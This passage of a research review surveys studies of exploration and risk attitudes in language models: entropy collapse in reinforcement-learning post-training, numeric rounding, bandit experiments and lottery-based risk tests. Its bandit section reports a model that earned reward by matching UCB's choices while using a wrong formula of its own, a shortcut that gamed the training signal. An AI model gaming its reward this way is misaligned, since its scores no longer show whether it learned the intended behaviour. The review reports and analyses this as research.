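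One version of REPO is mathematically equivalent to an entropy bonus. The trouble Cui and colleagues had with entropy bonuses may therefore come partly from using a fixed strength, which was too weak at some points in training and too strong at others.

Petrenko and colleagues tested their methods on AIME problems and on AppWorld, where an agent completes everyday tasks by writing code that operates simulated apps. GRPO lost nearly 90% of its entropy. REPO and ADAPO kept entropy steady and scored higher than GRPO and DAPO, the methods they modify. The link between entropy and accuracy was weaker on AIME, perhaps because the Qwen3 models had already been trained heavily on such problems.

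The researchers argue that entropy over the whole of training matters more than entropy at the end. They show that the total entropy accumulated up to a checkpoint correlates with its accuracy. But this total grows with every update, so later checkpoints would have more of it even if entropy had no effect on learning. Training the models on a second task gives better evidence. After training on AIME, a model trained with GRPO learned AppWorld much less well than one trained with REPO, and the same was true when the tasks were swapped. Each result is an average over three seeds. The models differed in more than their entropy, but this is what one would expect if a model whose entropy had collapsed had trouble finding new behaviour.

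### Rounding errors

Petrenko and colleagues also found a cause of collapse unrelated to rewards. Most developers train language models in BF16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. For example, BF16 stores the log of a 1% probability, −4.605, as −4.594. The training software uses these rounded values to calculate how much a token's probability has changed, and so whether the change has reached its limit.

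With rounding, more tokens reached the upper limit and fewer reached the lower one, which had the opposite effect to clip-higher. Rounding changed the outcome for fewer than one token in 1,000, but as with Clip-Cov, a few tokens can be enough to affect entropy.

The researchers proved that rounding inflates the calculated change on average, but the proof doesn't show that the effect is large. For a token with a probability of 1%, their formula gives an inflation of only about 0.008%. Their experiment is more convincing. They kept these values at full precision and trained in FP16, a 16-bit format with more digits. DAPO's entropy on AppWorld had collapsed before they did this, but afterwards it rose rapidly with the same model, data and reward.

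Number format matters for any attempt to divide behaviour between architecture and training. Most papers barely mention this incidental part of training, yet here it determined whether the policy became narrower or broader. Petrenko and colleagues suggest that rounding caused some reported cases of entropy collapse. Comparing algorithms from different laboratories is therefore risky unless the numerical settings match.

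Their best result came from RLOO, a simple algorithm that makes only one update from each batch and so doesn't need the limits. After the switch to FP16, its best checkpoint, from a 32-billion-weight model, completed 79% of AppWorld's normal test tasks and 71% of its harder ones. The training included no special protection for entropy, which suggests that using fresh attempts for every update can provide much of the same protection.

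### Raising the temperature afterwards

Tan, Parascandolo and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training*, found that raising the temperature to spread out probabilities concentrated by training no longer helps some recent reasoning models. They ran several models at temperatures of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and measured pass@k for up to 16 attempts.

A higher temperature improved the results for QwQ-32B, an earlier reasoning model, and for a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. It didn't improve the results for MiMo-7B-RL or the "Thinking" versions of Qwen3, and sometimes made them worse. The most useful comparison is within Qwen3, where the 4-billion-parameter Instruct model benefited and the Thinking model of the same size did not. Tan and colleagues attribute this to the Thinking model's additional reinforcement learning. In that model, the most likely token typically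 had a probability above 90%, and the top two together more than 99%.

However, every temperature in the test was below 1, so the experiment only compared different amounts of sharpening, which makes the model favour likely tokens even more. For example, if a token has a probability of 90% and there is only one alternative, a temperature of 0.6 raises it to 97.5%. The researchers left out higher temperatures because they can lead to endless repetition. Some benchmarks also left little room for improvement. With 16 attempts, the Thinking model solved 97% of the problems on one and 99% on another.

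The result still agrees with Yue and colleagues' finding that raising a trained model's temperature to match the base model's entropy recovered only a little of the lost coverage. Raising the temperature weakens a model's preference for its first choice but doesn't change how it ranks the options. If training has moved a good alternative below several bad ones, a higher temperature will mostly produce the bad ones.

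Tan and colleagues looked for the missing variety in the network's intermediate layers. Token probabilities computed directly from the activity of these layers had much higher entropy than the final output. They describe the layers as a reservoir of exploration, and propose a sampling method that draws on them when the model's prediction is uncertain. Across five models and six benchmarks, the method raised accuracy by 0.61 percentage points with a single attempt and by 1.03 points with 16.

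These modest gains suggest that some of the uncertainty in the intermediate layers is useful, but not that training left a large store of alternative solutions there. Entropy was high in the middle layers of all the models examined, including those that responded well to temperature. It may be high simply because the calculation isn't finished halfway through the network.

### Harmless collapse and useless entropy

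*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares several training methods at two model sizes and finds that accuracy doesn't follow entropy. With one method, GTPO, entropy fell almost to zero early in training, yet the resulting models solved 61.0% and 71.0% of the problems in MATH500 when they always chose the most likely token. Another method, DAPO, did better at the larger size, solving 77.2%.

Low entropy is harmless when the lost variety consisted of mistakes, or when only one response is sensible. It also does little harm if training is nearly over and the user wants a single reliable answer. Petrenko and colleagues found that differences in entropy confined to the last few steps hardly affected performance. Losing entropy matters more when someone will sample many attempts, combine them by voting, or train the model further on another task.

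High entropy can be useful. *Reasoning with Exploration* reports that it is positively correlated with exploratory reasoning. But a model also has high entropy when it gives synonyms similar probabilities, produces nonsense, or moves at random among a few safe options, as Malegaonkar and colleagues' penalised agents did.

Methods that protect entropy can fail badly too. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a 7-billion-weight model trained with Clip-Cov solved 60.8% of MATH500 after 3,600 steps and 0.2% after 4,000. Its responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a properly marked final answer dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. Almost every attempt then failed, so the rewards no longer differed within a group, leaving the model no way to recover.

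Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes both problems in a single project, which trained a small language model to answer questions using a search tool. Entropy collapsed in the first version and exploded in the next two. In the fourth, clip-higher alone was not enough. In the fifth, Clip-Cov brought entropy under control, and its swings shrank over time. When entropy collapses and then explodes, Verma advises checking it alongside the spread of the rewards and response length. In the failed Clip-Cov run, checking those two measurements would have shown that, regardless of its entropy, the model was no longer learning.

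## Training a model to explore

The remedies for entropy collapse mostly preserve variety that a model already has. Developers can also train for exploration directly, either with tasks that a network can solve only by exploring or with extra reward for novelty. If training sets the behaviour, this should make a network more exploratory without a change to its architecture. It often does, but the resulting strategies tend to fit the training tasks closely, and scores can improve even when exploration falls.

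### Exploration learned from many tasks

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, trained a small recurrent network on 20,000 bandit tasks. Each task lasted 100 rounds and had two options that paid either 1 or 0, with new payoff probabilities for each task. In each round, the network received its previous choice, the resulting reward and the round number. A fixed preference for one option could not help, so to earn more, the network had to find out which option was better in each task and then choose it.

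The researchers then froze the weights and tested the network on new tasks. It still improved from round to round because its memory held what it had seen so far. Its regret was lower than that of two standard bandit algorithms, Thompson sampling and upper confidence bound (UCB), but higher than that of the Gittins index, the best possible strategy for this task. These results come from the best five of 100 training settings, so a typical run would have done worse.

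In another of their tasks, the network had to give up immediate reward to get information. Nine of the 11 options gave 1 point and one gave 5. The last gave between 0.1 and 1, and the exact amount revealed which option gave 5. Each episode had five rounds. Trying the ten ordinary options one by one, and staying with the 5-point option once it turns up, earns 11 points on average. Playing the informative option first earns an average of 0.55 in that round and 5 in each of the other four, or 20.55 in total. The trained network did this, while UCB and Thompson sampling couldn't use the clue. This is a clear case of seeking information, because neither randomness nor a preference for novelty would explain why the network always began with the same low-reward option.

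Architecture still mattered. Without the reward fed back as an input, the network performed at chance because it had no information about which options were good. In a harder visual task, networks with two stacked memory layers reached top performance after training on 43% of random seeds, compared with 26% for networks with a single layer.

Transformers can learn to explore too. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) cites several papers from 2022 and 2023 in which researchers trained transformers on records of reinforcement learning agents or experts performing tasks. The transformers then explored new, related tasks. Krishnamurthy and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary language models would explore without this training.

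### Language models without special training

Researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a task with five options, one that paid out 60% of the time and four that paid out 40% of the time. With a basic prompt, in more than 60% of its 500-round runs, GPT-4 at some point stopped choosing the best option and never went back to it. Other combinations of model and prompt had the opposite problem and kept choosing all the options about equally.

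The only combination of model and prompt that explored well was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, step-by-step reasoning, and a summary of how often it had chosen each option and the average reward from each. Without the summary, GPT-4 failed to explore well. Its weights were the same in both cases, so a model that fails to explore by default may still be able to. But the summary also did the counting and averaging for the model, and in more complex tasks nobody may know how to write a useful summary.

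In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemma 2 models choose among ten options over 50 rounds. With written reasoning, the model with 2 billion weights tried only four options on average, and those with 9 and 27 billion tried six or seven. Without written reasoning, all three models tried two or three. The models settled early on the best option they had seen and hardly tried anything new after about ten rounds.

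The smallest model also tended to copy frequent options. When one option appeared many times in its history, it chose that option 96% of the time, regardless of the reward, compared with 14% for the largest model. Schmied and colleagues suspect that this copying comes from pretraining, which rewards a model for continuing patterns. That is plausible, but pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because all three sizes had learned to predict text.

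The models' written reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but even when it was, they chose the option that had looked best so far in 64% of cases. Reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning narrowed this gap between reasoning and choices and increased exploration, though their strategies were still suboptimal. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) reports a similar gap in newer models. It examines points where a reference learner would widen the set of explanations it considers. At 53% to 65% of these points, the models' predictions had already shifted in the right direction, but ten of the 13 models never chose to widen the set.

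In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) tested three more recent models on a very easy task. Three options paid 75, 50 and 25 every time, so a single play of each was enough to find the best. They varied only the options' names, which were either random strings or the words "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", assigned correctly or with the top and bottom swapped. The table gives regret on a scale from 0 (always the best option) to 1 (always the worst). UCB, which doesn't use the names, scores 0.15.

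| Model | Random names | Correct ranks | Swapped ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | .16 | .00 | .79 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | .29 | .04 | .79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | .15 | .13 | .27 |

When the options had neutral names, Qwen and Gemini matched the standard algorithm, a clear improvement on the models of 2024. When the names were swapped, Qwen and OLMo mostly kept choosing the worst option because of its name. Gemini's regret also rose to 0.56 in another version, where the options were clothes to recommend and had misleading names. Each condition had only ten runs, and none of these models is among the strongest of late 2026, but the effects on Qwen and OLMo are too large to be noise.

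The models also usually explored more when the researchers made the payoffs negative (−25, −50 and −75), although this leaves the task the same. Austin and colleagues attribute both effects to associations learned in pretraining. The models surely learned the meaning of "Highest" that way, but their post-training may also have taught them to take a user's labels at face value.

### Teaching a model an exploration algorithm

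Instead of hoping that a model explores, one can train it to copy an algorithm that does. UCB adds a bonus for uncertainty to each option's average payoff $Q_a$ and chooses the option with the highest total:

$$Q_a + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N_a}}$$

Here $t$ is the number of rounds so far, $N_a$ is how often the algorithm has chosen option $a$, and $C$ sets how much uncertainty counts. Suppose $C$ is 0.5 and 20 rounds have passed:

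| Option | Times chosen | Average payoff | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | .70 | .25 | .95 |
| B | 6 | .50 | .35 | .85 |
| C | 2 | .40 | .61 | 1.01 |

A greedy player would choose A, but UCB chooses C, which has paid the least so far, because two plays are too few to estimate its average reliably. If C then pays nothing, its average falls to 0.27 and its total to 0.77, and UCB returns to A. But the bonus of a neglected option keeps growing with $\ln t$, so UCB eventually tries it again.

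Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, compared several ways to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion weights on bandit tasks with five options. The first was supervised fine-tuning on about 32,000 UCB decisions with the arithmetic written out. The others were reinforcement learning with three different rewards:

- The payoff itself. This is a noisy guide, because a good choice can pay badly by chance.
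- The chosen option's true average, rescaled so that the worst option earns 0 and the best earns 1. If the averages are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the middle option always earns 0.5.
- A reward of 1 for choosing the same option as UCB and 0 for any other. The model has to find its own reasoning.

Training episodes lasted 50 rounds and test episodes lasted 300. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's results over 64 test episodes on the kind of task it had trained on. A "greedy choice" is the option with the highest average so far. The last column counts episodes in which the player never chose the best option from round 150 onwards.

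| Player | Average payoff | Best option chosen | Greedy choices | Best option abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy algorithm | 1.01 | 72% | 98% | 16 of 64 |
| Thompson sampling | 1.00 | 79% | 85% | 0 |
| UCB | 1.04 | 81% | 95% | 3 |
| Qwen before training | 0.79 | 63% | 65% | 0 |
| Fine-tuned on UCB decisions | 1.05 | 81% | 96% | 4 |
| Reinforcement learning, payoff | 1.01 | 80% | 92% | 3 |
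| Reinforcement learning, true average | 1.01 | 81% | 96% | 4 |
| Reinforcement learning, matching UCB | 1.05 | 86% | 97% | 6 |

Training succeeded by the usual measures, with all four trained versions doing about as well as the standard algorithms in episodes six times longer than any they had trained on. But they did so by exploring less. The model's share of greedy choices clearly rose, from 65% before training to between 92% and 97% after. It also began to give up on the best option, which it had never done before, but this finding rests on only three to six episodes per version, so it is weak evidence for ranking the training methods.

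Less exploration isn't always worse. Much of the original model's exploring was wasteful, since after hundreds of rounds it still passed over the best-looking option a third of the time. But a user who runs the system only once may care more about the few episodes that go badly wrong than about average performance.

### Why the training rewarded greed

The purely greedy algorithm earned 0.91 per round over the first 50 rounds, the same as UCB, and fell behind only later. Training episodes ended at round 50, so they hardly penalised a model for settling on one option too early. The researchers also kept the version of each model with the lowest regret, which could further favour greedy versions.

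Chen and colleagues point to another cause for the version that earned its reward by matching UCB. As an episode goes on, UCB itself mostly picks the option with the highest average. A model can therefore match most of its choices without learning when to explore. In 98% of its written reasoning, this version used a formula of its own:

$$Q_a + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln (N_a+1)}{N_a}}$$

The only change is that $N_a+1$ replaces $t$. In the example, the totals become 0.93, 0.78 and 0.77, so the model stays with A. The bonus for a neglected option no longer grows, so the model may never go back to it. The correct formula had appeared early in training, often with arithmetic mistakes, and the researchers suspect that training discouraged the formula because those mistakes led to bad results.

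Before training, the smaller model abandoned the best option in eight of 64 episodes. Reinforcement learning on the true averages cut this to one episode and raised the average payoff from 0.43 to 0.75, while rewards for matching UCB increased the number of such episodes to 11. Whether training made a model more likely to abandon the best option therefore depended on both the reward and the starting model, even within one model family.

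### Rewarding a useful failure

In games and online shopping tasks that reward only final success, ordinary reinforcement learning gives a failed attempt no reward, even if it revealed how to succeed next time. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed this in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* by letting a model attempt the same task up to three times. After each failure, the model writes a reflection to read during the next attempt. Actions in the first attempt also receive 60% of the reward from the second and 36% from the third.

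They trained Qwen3-4B this way and compared it with the best of four ordinary reinforcement learning methods, using the same number of attempts per update. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Task | Ordinary training, first attempt | Ordinary training, within three | Linked attempts, first attempt | Linked attempts, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
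| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

On MineSweeper and Webshop, the new training made the first attempt worse and the overall result much better. We would expect this if the model spent its first attempt gathering information, as Wang and colleagues' network did with the informative option. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the whole board is visible from the start, so the gain must come mainly from learning from mistakes. Some of the gain on the other two tasks probably does too.

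### Novelty bonuses for language models

Counting exact repeats is no better a measure of novelty for long answers than for video-game screens. In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) instead measure novelty using the model's internal activity. They average the last layer's activity over the tokens of an answer, compress the result to 512 numbers, and apply E3B's elliptical bonus, comparing each answer with the others to the same prompt.

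They first tested the measure without any training. The model wrote a large pool of answers to each problem, and the method repeatedly picked the one least like those already picked. A checker then marked only the chosen answers. With Qwen2.5-14B, this improved on random picks by more than 50% on four sets of problems, measured by how many answers the checker had to mark before finding a correct one. The model still had to write the whole pool, so the method reduces only the checking. It might be useful where checking is expensive, as with proteins that need laboratory tests.

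Stronger models benefited more. A Qwen model with half a billion weights gained nothing or got worse, perhaps because its internal activity doesn't distinguish new approaches from new kinds of incoherence. Raising the temperature to 1.5 also stopped the method from working. The researchers suspect that incoherent answers look novel too, which would make this failure similar to the noisy-TV problem.

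Tuyls and colleagues added the bonus to the reward for correctness during training. Suppose a model gives four answers, three nearly identical and one unrelated. With the constant $\lambda$ in the bonus set to 1, the three similar answers get 0.25 each and the unrelated one gets 0.5. If all four are correct, the model learns nothing from them under ordinary GRPO, but the bonus favours the rarer solution. If all four are wrong, the bonus favours the rarer mistake, which at least moves the model away from an approach that isn't working.

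They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and measured pass@k for up to 256 attempts. At high $k$, ordinary GRPO fell below the original model, as in many earlier studies, while the version with the bonus matched or exceeded it. On AIME 2024, the version with the bonus solved as many problems in 80 attempts as the GRPO version did in 256. But AIME 2024 has just 30 problems, and at low $k$ the bonus slightly reduced the gains from training. A rival method that gives extra reward to improbable correct answers did better on AIME up to about 64 attempts.

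The researchers also found that the original model assigned lower probability to the new version's answers, and they take this as a sign of new behaviour. The lower probability could equally reflect unusual wording, since a bonus for unusual internal activity might encourage either. The pass@k results are better evidence that some of the variety is useful.

A simpler option is to base the bonus on counts of final answers, as in a 2025 method by Song and colleagues that Tuyls and colleagues cite. This can help a model stop repeating a wrong answer but, like inverse-probability scaling, it doesn't encourage the model to find a second route to the right one.

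### The same search on differently trained models

A search method can also make a model explore, without changing its weights, by controlling how it uses its attempts. In *Know Thy Reasoner*, Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026) tested one such method on eight versions of three models, using 1,024 hard mathematics problems. The model began 32 solutions, and the method kept the six openings that differed most from one another. It then used the remaining attempts to improve those six, either by branching off where the model had been most uncertain or by having the model criticise its failed solution and try again. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, with 16 independent attempts as the baseline.

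| Version | Independent attempts | Branching | Self-criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, base | 90.0 | 63.8 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3 4B, instruct | 91.2 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Qwen3 4B, after reinforcement learning | 68.9 | 74.7 | 73.7 |
| OLMo 3 7B, base | 85.1 | 90.7 | 88.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B, instruct | 68.0 | 81.5 | 80.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B, after reinforcement learning | 72.0 | 83.0 | 78.1 |
| Nemotron 3 30B, base | 92.8 | 77.3 | 83.2 |
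| Nemotron 3 30B, post-trained | 49.9 | 64.4 | 69.4 |

The search made the base versions of Qwen and Nemotron perform much worse, but every post-trained version performed about the same or better. Base and post-trained versions in the same family share an architecture, so training must have changed how the model responds to the search.

Choraria and colleagues attribute this to diversity. Suppose a model's average attempt succeeds 10% of the time, but one approach succeeds 30% of the time. Sixteen independent attempts solve the problem 81% of the time. If the model uses the good approach in 20% of its attempts, 11 attempts have about a 91% chance of including it, and five more attempts with that approach succeed 83% of the time, so concentrating on it is slightly better. If the model uses it in only 10% of attempts, it needs 22 attempts to be 90% sure of finding it, which is more than the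 16 available. A base model that spreads its attempts over many approaches is more likely to use the good one this rarely.

In their measurements, the base versions did give more varied answers, though much of the extra variety came from wrong ones. But the search helped OLMo's base version, which was also more varied than its instruct version. There seems to be a simpler pattern in the baselines. The five versions that solved the fewest problems on their own all gained, while the three that solved at least 90% got worse or barely changed. Some of the baselines were low because responses hit the length limit before reaching an answer. This happened often with the post-trained Nemotron, and the researchers say it inflated that model's gain.

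A smaller experiment used the branching search to collect attempts for reinforcement learning on Qwen3 1.7B. With this method, the base version reached an accuracy of 16%, compared with 27% under ordinary training, and the post-trained version reached 59%, compared with 61%. The experiment covered only one model and 128 test problems, and the team hadn't adjusted the search for training. Still, forcing exploration can evidently hold back learning in a model that already explores widely.

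### How far trained exploration carries over

Trained strategies still work well on longer or larger versions of the tasks they were trained on. Chen and colleagues' models handled longer episodes, and when the researchers doubled the number of options to ten, their performance stayed steady while the untrained model did much worse. Jiang and colleagues' model still outperformed an ordinarily trained one when puzzles had more boxes and boards had more mines.

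It also did well on types of household chore it had not practised. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of a home, the researchers trained it on four types of chore and tested it on two others. It succeeded 81% of the time on one and 50% on the other, compared with 58% and 36% for ordinary training. However, the unfamiliar chores took place in the same simulation, with similar rooms and commands. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) reports that training agents to explore before they act also helped in simulated science experiments and a crafting game.

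Transfer fails when a new task breaks an assumption the model learned from the old ones. Wang and colleagues trained some networks on pairs of options whose payoff probabilities always added up to one, so a poor result from one option was evidence in favour of the other. These networks did worse than others on independent options, where that inference is false. Chen and colleagues' models learned to settle quickly when payoffs were fairly consistent, and did poorly when payoffs became noisier without the averages moving further apart. A model they fine-tuned on UCB decisions with payoffs of only 0 or 1 made arithmetic errors when payoffs were negative. In one such test, it did not follow its own calculation 78% of the time.

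In all these cases, training taught a rule about how much evidence is enough, and the right amount differs between tasks. None of these studies trained a model on bandits and then tested it on something as different as household chores or mathematics. On present evidence, training can reliably produce exploration within a family of tasks, but it has not been shown to produce a general disposition to explore.

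## Testing whether post-training changes risk-taking

Researchers have used one-off bets, which separate risk-taking from information-seeking, to test whether post-training makes language models more cautious. They have shown that training can set a model's attitude to a particular kind of bet, but there is much weaker evidence that ordinary post-training makes models cautious in general.

### How researchers elicit a risk attitude

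The simplest method is to ask the model how it feels about risk. A better one is to have it choose between lotteries and work out what its choices imply. Economists assume that a chooser attaches a utility $u(x)$ to each amount of money $x$. If utility rises ever more slowly as the amount grows, the chooser is risk-averse. The certainty equivalent (CE) of a lottery is the sure amount that the chooser values exactly as much as the lottery:

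$$u(\text{CE}) = \sum_i p_i\, u(x_i)$$

Wang, Li and Chen (2025) give an example with two options in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*. Option A is an even chance of 100 or 200 dollars, and option B is a 60% chance of 120 dollars and a 40% chance of 140. On average, A pays 150 dollars and B pays 128. If the chooser's utility is the square root of the amount, A's expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 14.14 = 12.07, which squares to a certainty equivalent of 145.7 dollars. B's is 127.8, so the chooser takes A. A far more cautious chooser, with a utility of $-1/x^2$, values A at 126.5 dollars and B at 126.9, and takes B. Choosing A therefore rules out only strong risk aversion, which is why researchers fit a utility function to many choices.

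The fitted model also has to allow for inconsistency. A common version gives the probability of choosing the riskier option as

$$P(\text{risky}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\kappa\,(U_{\text{risky}}-U_{\text{safe}})}}$$

where each $U$ is an expected utility and $\kappa$ measures how closely the choices follow it. If $\kappa$ is near zero, the model chooses almost at random, whatever its utility function.

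Another common test gives the model 10 dollars and asks how much it would stake on an even chance of doubling the stake or losing it. The bet breaks even on average, so in theory a risk-averse model should stake nothing, a risk-loving model should stake everything, and a risk-neutral model has no reason to prefer any amount. A stake of 5 dollars could reflect a moderate attitude to risk, but it could just as well come from a habit of choosing the middle value or from averaging random answers.

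### Tuning one model for good behaviour

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) ran an early controlled test in *How Ethical Should AI Be?* They used supervised fine-tuning to make four versions of one model derived from Mistral 7B. Three learned from about 60 example conversations each, chosen to teach harmlessness, helpfulness or honesty, and the fourth learned from all three sets. The researchers held back a quarter of the examples for testing. They then asked each version 180 times to describe its attitude to risk, and 100 times how much of 10 dollars it would stake on the even gamble. They also repeated the stake question after telling the model that it was risk-loving or risk-averse.

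| Version | Most common self-description | Stake, no instruction | Told it is risk-loving | Told it is risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | risk-loving (81%) | 6.98 | 6.16 | 5.52 |
| Harmless | risk-neutral (100%) | 5.00 | 5.20 | 0.37 |
| Helpful | risk-neutral (99%) | 4.98 | 5.31 | 1.82 |
| Honest | risk-neutral (66%) | 4.62 | 4.96 | 1.94 |
| All three | risk-averse (98%) | 1.82 | 0.99 | 0.65 |

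The version trained on all three sets staked $0.99 even when told to be risk-loving, compared with $6.16 for the starting model. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that this kind of training creates a lasting risk aversion that instructions can't easily override.

However, the starting model is a poor basis for comparison because it barely followed the instructions either. Its average stake fell by only 0.64 dollars when the instruction changed from risk-loving to risk-averse, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.49, with 100 answers in each condition. Its answers were very scattered, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. Picking whole numbers from 0 to 10 at random would give an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 3.2. The starting model's middling stakes may therefore be mostly noise, in which case training made an erratic model consistent rather than making a bold model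 cautious. Randomness is a weaker explanation for its self-descriptions, since random answers would have been risk-loving only a third of the time.

The three versions trained on a single goal followed the instructions much better than the starting model. Only the combined version stayed cautious when told to be risk-loving. It was also trained on three times as many examples as the others, so its caution could come from either the amount of training or the combination of goals. The comparison also lacks a version trained on a similar number of examples unrelated to ethics, which would show what fine-tuning does by itself.

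The experiment compares a post-trained model with the same model after a little more post-training, so it can't show anything about pretraining. The researchers call their starting model, OpenPipe's *mistral-ft-optimized-1227*, a "base" model, but its model card describes it as a merge of four models that their developers had already fine-tuned.

### The revised experiment

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, repeated the test with a different starting model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, and a wider range of tasks. In one, the model rates its willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. Another replaces the even gamble with a 33% chance to win two and a half times the stake. In a third, the model chooses among six options, numbered here from 1 (a sure $28) to 6 (an even chance of $2 or $70). In the last, it chooses how much to put into a stock fund instead of government bonds, on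 a scale from 0 to 10.

| Version | Self-rating | Stake out of 10 | Option chosen (1 to 6) | Stock fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.28 | 5.65 | 4.50 | 5.84 |
| Harmless | 6.27 | 3.62 | 4.05 | 5.40 |
| Helpful | 7.02 | 4.71 | 2.00 | 6.92 |
| Honest | 6.03 | 3.77 | 2.00 | 6.26 |
| All three | 4.05 | 1.05 | 2.00 | 3.49 |

This starting model does follow instructions. It staked $8.76 when told to be risk-loving and $1.78 when told to be risk-averse, so its choices were not just noise. The combined version staked nothing under either instruction. It also had the lowest or joint-lowest average on every task, which makes the case for a real shift stronger than in 2024.

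But its behaviour may reflect a fixed answer rather than a preference. The model rated its willingness to take risks at 6.22 when told to be risk-loving and 4.08 when told to be risk-averse, so the instruction affected its self-rating. Yet it still staked nothing and chose the second of the six options every time, whatever the instruction. That option is labelled B in the published prompt, so a model that habitually answered "B" would look equally cautious. Training also seems to have damaged other abilities, since the model's score on a sentiment-recognition test fell from 70% to 17%.

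The results for single goals are inconsistent. Each of the three versions now described itself as risk-averse in all 100 answers, although in 2024 the harmless and helpful versions had almost always described themselves as risk-neutral. The helpful and honest versions also put more into the stock fund than the starting model did, despite describing themselves as risk-averse. The starting model's self-description is uncertain too, because one table in the paper lists its answers as mostly risk-neutral and almost never risk-loving, while another lists them as mostly risk-loving and never risk-neutral.

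The wording of the new bet is also ambiguous. If "win two and a half times the amount you bet" means a profit on top of the returned stake, the bet gains 15.5 cents per dollar on average. If it includes the stake, the bet loses 17.5 cents per dollar on average, and anyone who cared only about the average would stake nothing. Training might have changed how the model interprets this wording instead of how willing it is to take risks.

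Ouyang and colleagues also gave the combined training to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, a Llama model and a Qwen model. Across these and Mistral, they estimate that a 10% rise in a model's score on ethical questions reduces its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%. They asked each model the same questions 500 times, but the estimate depends on only five changes in ethical score. Mistral's score changed the most, and GPT-4o's barely changed. Among released models, those with better safety rankings tended to be more cautious, but the link explained only about 9% of the variation in rankings.

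### Base models and their tuned versions

Wang and colleagues included true base models, so their comparison is more useful for separating pretraining from post-training. They gave six models a 13-question test of risk tolerance from personal finance. Higher scores mean more willingness to take risks. They used neutral, aggressive and cautious prompts. They also fitted many kinds of utility function to each model's choices between lotteries, and measured how well the best one predicted choices left out of the fitting.

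| Model | Neutral prompt | Aggressive prompt | Cautious prompt | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 27.8 | 31.2 | 21.4 | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 25.6 | 42.2 | 14.7 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 26.9 | 38.2 | 17.9 | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruct | 22.7 | 44.6 | 15.9 | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 27.8 | 33.3 | 25.0 | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 24.9 | 31.4 | 21.5 | 60% |

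With a neutral prompt, the instruct versions scored 2 to 4 points lower than their base models, but every model stayed in the "average" category. Post-training had a much larger effect on how far the score moved with the prompt. The gap between scores under the aggressive and cautious prompts grew from 10 points to 27 in Llama, and from 20 to 29 in Qwen. Ordinary post-training made these models slightly more cautious by default but also easier to steer towards risk, which is nearly the opposite of what Ouyang and colleagues found in their combined version.

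The instruct models' choices were also easier to predict. Wang and colleagues suggest that the other models follow a more complicated decision pattern, but inconsistency would also make their choices harder to predict. If a model picks its preferred option only 70% of the time, no rule can predict more than 70% of its choices on average. A base model might have much the same attitude to risk as its instruct version but express it less reliably.

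The study can't isolate the effect of preference tuning, although its abstract contrasts instruction-tuned models with "RLHF-aligned" ones (trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback). The developers of both instruct models had already used preference tuning on them. The last two models in the table are a mathematics model and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, and neither shows what preference tuning adds. Testing Llama or Qwen just before and just after preference tuning would measure its effect directly.

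Wang and colleagues also tried to give models a chosen risk attitude. Prompts moved it in the right direction, but the researchers could not control by how much. Examples in the prompt gave unstable results, and further training worked best. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Liu, 2025) found that direct preference optimisation could make models' handling of losses more economically rational. Both studies trained models specifically to change their attitudes to risk, so neither shows that training for other purposes changes them.

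### Twelve finished models

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured risk attitudes more precisely. They asked twelve models to choose between two investments, each described by its average return and standard deviation, and to answer with a single letter. For seven of the models, they could read the probability of each letter directly. For the other five, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, they estimated it mostly from repeated answers. They assumed that a model values an investment at

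$$V = \mu - \beta\,(\sigma^2 + \mu^2)$$

where $\mu$ is the average return and $\sigma$ the standard deviation, both in percent. If $\beta$ is zero, the model cares only about the average return, and if it is positive, the model is risk-averse.

Every model had a positive $\beta$, ranging from 0.003 to 0.011. For small returns, an investor with logarithmic utility, a standard example of moderate caution, would have a $\beta$ of about 0.005, so some models were more risk-averse than this investor and others less. But models may not all be risk-averse on other tasks. Hartley, Hamill and colleagues (2025), in *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour*, found that most of the models they tested were risk-neutral.

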